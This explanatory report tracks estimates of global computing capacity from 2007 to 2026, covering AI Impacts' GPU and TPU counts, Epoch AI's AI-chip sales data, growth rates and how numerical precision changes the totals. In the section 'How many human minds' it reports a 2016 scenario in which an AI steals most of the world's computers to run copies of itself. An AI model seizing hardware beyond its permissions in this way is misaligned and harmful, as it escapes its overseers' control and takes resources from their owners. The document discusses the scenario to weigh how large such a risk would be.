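The method of measuring floating-point performance matters far more for GPUs. The price of $3 per GFLOPS came from benchmark tests on six combinations of a GPU and an ordinary processor, and it included the cost of both chips. In 2017 AI Impacts collected manufacturers' peak ratings for GPUs alone and, allowing for some exaggeration, estimated $0.03 to $0.30 per GFLOPS. AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* attributes this tenfold to hundredfold difference to "error and noise", since prices could not have fallen so far in two years. AI Impacts did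 not find the whole cause and kept $3 as the upper limit.

Numerical precision is probably part of it. DGEMM, one of the benchmarks behind the $3 price, uses double-precision numbers, which take twice as many bits to store as single-precision ones. AI Impacts found that many of the processors in its data were up to 32 times slower at double precision than at single precision, or could not do double-precision arithmetic at all. A gaming card's FLOP/s rating can therefore be much higher for single precision than for double.

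At these lower prices, only the top of Naik's range was still impossible. Maintaining the bottom, 10^22 FLOP/s, was impossible at $3 per GFLOPS, but at $0.30 it would take 1.3% of world product, which is no more than the world may have spent on hardware. Maintaining the top, 10^24 FLOP/s, would take 125% of world product at $0.30 and 13% even at $0.03.

This does not make 10^22 likely, because people spend most of their hardware budget on phones, laptops, servers and disks, and little on the cheapest GPUs. If a tenth of all spending went to GPUs at $0.30 per GFLOPS, that tenth alone bought as much capacity as AI Impacts had calculated by pricing everything at $3. The 2016 estimate may therefore be about right, because it used too high a price but also counted too much of the spending.

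Separate evidence supports a real slowdown. In the GPU data that AI Impacts examined in 2017, performance per dollar rose tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 15% to 26% a year, compared with 78% a year on the older trend. If spending also grew by about 5% a year, as one market report found for 2005 to 2009, total capacity would have grown by roughly 21% to 33% a year. That is near the top of AI Impacts' range or a little above it, and far below 81%. But the GPU data covered only recent years and showed no slowing within them, and AI Impacts acknowledged that the older trend used different measures.

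Growth in the world's hardware probably slowed after 2007, but these estimates cannot show by how much because they mix instructions per second with two kinds of FLOP/s. AI Impacts has since added a notice to *Global computing capacity* that the page is out of date and may have been inaccurate even for 2015. The notice refers readers to a later count of GPUs and other AI chips.

### How many human minds

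AI Impacts used its total to ask how large a hardware overhang would be. Published estimates of the human brain's computing power ran from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18. Dividing the world's hardware by the median gives

2 × 10^20 ÷ 10^18 = 200 minds, and 1.5 × 10^21 ÷ 10^18 = 1,500 minds.

*What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (Grace, 2016) applied this to a scenario in which an AI steals most of the world's computers to run itself. If the AI were about as efficient as a brain, it would gain about as many extra minds as a project could hire for a few hundred million dollars a year. Grace gave Facebook as an example of such a project. An organization of that size would be formidable, but not more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

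The reassurance depends almost entirely on the median brain estimate. With the lowest estimate, the same hardware could run up to 50 million minds, nearly 1% of the world's population. With the highest, it could run less than a thousandth of one. The brain estimates span a factor of 300 billion and the hardware range a factor of 7.5, so a better count of the world's computers would hardly have narrowed the answer. The median is also only the middle of a list of published guesses made by different methods. With Hilbert and López's own figure for the brain, 10^17 nerve impulses per second, the hardware could run 2,000 to 15,000 minds.

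Grace chose the brain for comparison because it is the only known hardware that produces human intelligence, and because a program that emulates a brain might be roughly as efficient. Other AI designs could need much more hardware or much less.

Grace also projected the number of minds forward, and the result depends heavily on the disputed growth rate. At 25% a year, the world's computers would take about 70 years to grow from the equivalent of 1,500 minds to one for every person alive in 2016. At 86% a year, the study's rate for application-specific computers, they would take 25 years. Grace thought the faster rate implausible and told readers not to trust fifty-year projections of hardware at all. The chart's caption swaps the labels for the two hardware estimates, with 2 × 10^20 marked "high" and 1.5 × 10^21 marked "low".

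## Counting graphics and AI chips, 2023 to 2026

AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) is the later count that replaced the 2016 estimate. It covers GPUs and TPUs, the chips that Google designs for machine learning, and it does not start from the 2007 inventory. For GPUs, AI Impacts calculated for each year

capacity bought that year and still working = spending on GPUs × FLOP/s per dollar × share of chips still working

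and added up the years. In 2016 it had priced all hardware spending as if people bought only GPUs. This time it applied GPU prices to GPU spending alone.

The spending figures came from six market reports whose methods were behind a paywall. For FLOP/s per dollar at 32-bit precision, AI Impacts used trends that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had fitted in 2022 to a dataset of GPUs. It had little evidence on how long GPUs last and called its assumptions about their lifespan highly speculative.

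| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price trend used | Machine-learning GPUs | All GPUs | Best-value GPUs |
| Average life of a GPU | 3 years | 6 years | No GPU since 2010 has failed |
| GPUs (FLOP/s) | 1.40 × 10^21 | 3.95 × 10^21 | 7.71 × 10^21 |
| TPUs (FLOP/s) | 9 × 10^18 | 2.9 × 10^19 | 6.3 × 10^19 |
| Total (FLOP/s) | 1.41 × 10^21 | 3.98 × 10^21 | 7.77 × 10^21 |

The TPU row is mostly guesswork. Google had disclosed the capacity of only one data centre, in Oklahoma, and AI Impacts had to guess the capacity of the other six with TPUs. The guesses have little effect on the total, because TPUs make up less than 1% of it.

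To check its total, AI Impacts compared it with the computing used to train PaLM, a large Google language model. Google used 2.56 × 10^24 operations over 64 days, or about 4.6 × 10^17 per second, which is 0.01% of the estimated world capacity. AI Impacts found this share plausible, but the check is weak because 0.1% or 0.001% would probably have seemed plausible too.

In December 2024 AI Impacts added a caveat that its figures did not distinguish typical from maximum performance and probably reflect the maximum. Chips in real use run below their rated speed, for example when they wait for data from memory, so these GPUs could actually deliver less than 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

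### Growth since 2007

Hilbert and López's combined total for 2007 was about 2 × 10^20 instructions per second. If one instruction counts as one floating-point operation, capacity grew 20-fold by early 2023, or about 21% a year. AI Impacts' low and high estimates give growth rates of 13% and 26% a year. At the old rate of 81% a year, capacity would have reached about 2 × 10^24, which is 500 times the 2023 estimate.

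The two totals are only loosely comparable. The 2007 total is in MIPS, while AI Impacts used 32-bit FLOP/s. The 2007 total also includes ordinary processors, which AI Impacts left out, but this matters little because GPUs supplied 94% of it. An error in the 2007 GPU figure would matter more. If that figure is five times too high, growth since 2007 rises to about 32% a year and the earlier trend falls to about 70% a year. But even that lower trend would have produced roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP/s by 2023, about 50 times what AI Impacts found. None of the known problems is large enough to explain this gap, so growth in graphics capacity very probably slowed after 2007.

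### Counting chips from sales

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, counts fewer kinds of chip in more detail. Its *AI Chip Sales* database covers dedicated AI chips sold by the largest designers, starting in 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google, and 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI later added the Chinese designer Cambricon.

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter but seldom the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group estimates that number. It allocates the revenue among chip models, using Nvidia's remarks to investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated average price. The chip count depends heavily on this price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. That is about 4.2 million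 chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China. These figures provided a check on Epoch AI's model, which gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Hilbert and López had no comparable disclosure to test their GPU series against.

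Chips from the other designers are harder to count. Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's TPUs from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, using estimates of what each chip costs to make and how much profit Broadcom adds. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. Some revisions have been large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a 36% increase in estimated TPU capacity in January 2026 and, in March, a cut in the estimated number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. The second change removed about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, less than 5% of the world total.

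An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI converts other chips to this unit by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s, Nvidia's B200 as 2.5, and the H20, which Nvidia slowed to comply with American export rules for China, as 0.15. The unit therefore measures rated speed, as do the figures in AI Impacts' count.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) covered Epoch AI's first total, published on 8 January 2026. Epoch AI raised the figure in May, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) puts sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were in operation if chips take three months to install. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual chips extend about a factor of 1.5 either way. Applied to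 the total, that margin would give 13 to 30 million, but the total's error should be smaller if the errors for different chips are independent.

Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have failed or been retired. AI Impacts' result depended heavily on how long GPUs last, but lifespan has little effect on Epoch AI's total because most of the chips are new. Removing every AI chip sold in 2022 and 2023 would lower the total by only 8%.

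Detailed counts also help estimate how much computation a government could restrict, a question MIRI asked in 2014. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Ownership is less concentrated in the companies best known for AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

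### Total stock and new additions

Annual sales and the running total grow at different rates. In the table below, the figures for 2022 to 2024 are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates as of January 2026, and those for 2025 are derived from the May total.

| | Sold during the year (million H100-equivalents) | Running total at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
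| 2025 | about 13 | about 20 |

In 2025 new sales were about 2.5 times those of the year before, while the total nearly tripled.

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The group presents this as growth in the total stock, but it fitted the trend to the capacity sold each quarter, so the rate describes growth in new additions. The stock and the additions would grow equally fast under steady exponential growth.

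Growth has not been steady, however. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. They had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The 3.3-fold rate is an average that includes that surge. Applying it to the stock at the end of 2025 gives 66 million H100-equivalents a year later. If sales in 2026 are instead 2.5 times those of 2025, the total will be about 53 million.

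Juniewicz and You saw some signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. *Compute Forecast*, by Europe 2031, does predict a slowdown. It measures AI computing by the electric power of data centres and projects that growth will fall from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because the world cannot quickly build enough of the machines that print advanced chips. Growth in power understates growth in computing, since newer chips do more operations per watt.

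Rated speed can also understate growth in what the chips can do. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), Li estimated how much work the world's AI chips could do in running AI agents, accounting for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' rated speed in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

### How precision changes the total

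Comparing 20 million H100-equivalents with the 2007 total requires converting them into operations per second, and the result depends on the precision of the arithmetic. A chip can store a number in 64, 32, 16 or 8 bits, and using fewer bits makes calculation faster but rounding coarser. AI models tolerate coarse rounding, so Nvidia added tensor cores to its chips, which are circuits that multiply large blocks of low-precision numbers very quickly.

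Nvidia rates the server version of the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers on its tensor cores. At that rate the stock at the end of 2025 comes to

2 × 10^7 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

The rating for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, without the tensor cores, is only 67 trillion, and the same chips total 1.3 × 10^21. The tensor cores can also take 32-bit numbers, but they first round them to fewer digits.

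| Precision | One H100 (trillion operations per second) | 20 million H100-equivalents (operations per second) | Multiple of 2007 total | Growth per year since 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 1,979 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 200 | 34% |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 989 | 2.0 × 10^22 | 100 | 29% |
| 32-bit, tensor cores | 495 | 9.9 × 10^21 | 50 | 24% |
| 32-bit, ordinary | 67 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 7 | 11% |

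The choice of precision changes the answer 30-fold. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is closest to what graphics cards did in 2007, but counting only that leaves out the circuits AI developers use. The last row is probably also too high, because it treats every H100-equivalent as a real H100. A B200 counts as 2.5 H100s because of its 8-bit speed, but its advantage in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is much smaller.

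The capacity of AI chips is far below the old trend at every precision. Growth of 81% a year from 2007 would have reached about 9 × 10^24 by the end of 2025, more than 200 times even the 8-bit figure. AI chip capacity is now growing faster than that trend, but if 16-bit capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would still take about 19 years to catch up.

The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources* (2023) compares the 550,000 H100s that Nvidia expected to ship in 2023 with the existing capacity of the world's public cloud services, and the result depends on numerical precision. At 64-bit precision, which scientists use for simulations, the chips would add about 14 × 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly half of the newsletter's guess for existing capacity. With 32-bit numbers on tensor cores, they would add about eight times the existing capacity. That ratio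 is probably too high, because the H100 rating behind it appears to assume that the chip can skip half of the calculations. The estimate of existing capacity may also be too low. One reader replied that China's industry ministry had reported 197 × 10^18 FLOP/s for China alone, though without stating the precision.

### Phones, PCs and consoles

In early 2023, AI chips were a small part of the world's computing capacity, so their fast growth was weak evidence about growth in the total. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia and Google sold about 0.4 million H100-equivalents between the start of 2022 and March 2023. Those chips provided about 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, less than 1% of AI Impacts' total for all GPUs and TPUs. Including chips sold before 2022 would raise the share, but probably to no more than a few percent. Gaming cards and other graphics chips made up most of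 the rest.

If AI chips held 1% of the world's capacity and grew 3.3-fold in a year while everything else grew by 20%, the total would grow by 22%. The total grows faster as the share of AI chips rises, and by the end of 2025 their share was much larger. How much larger depends on the precision of the arithmetic. At 32 bits, the AI chips of 2025 had about a third of the capacity that AI Impacts found in all GPUs and TPUs in 2023. At 16 bits, they had five times that 2023 figure, although some gaming cards would also have more capacity at this precision.

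AI Impacts' count comes closest to covering consumer devices. At least one of its market reports seems to include the graphics circuits built into phones and computers, such as Apple's. AI Impacts warned that its total may be much too low if the reports cover only separate cards. Either way, the count omits the main processors of phones, PCs and consoles, which made up nearly all of Hilbert and López's general-purpose group. The Chip Letter excluded consumer devices because using billions of them on one problem would be too difficult in practice. Epoch AI leaves out even gaming GPUs, although some AI developers use them. AI Impacts suggested that a count based on the output of semiconductor factories might cover all processors.
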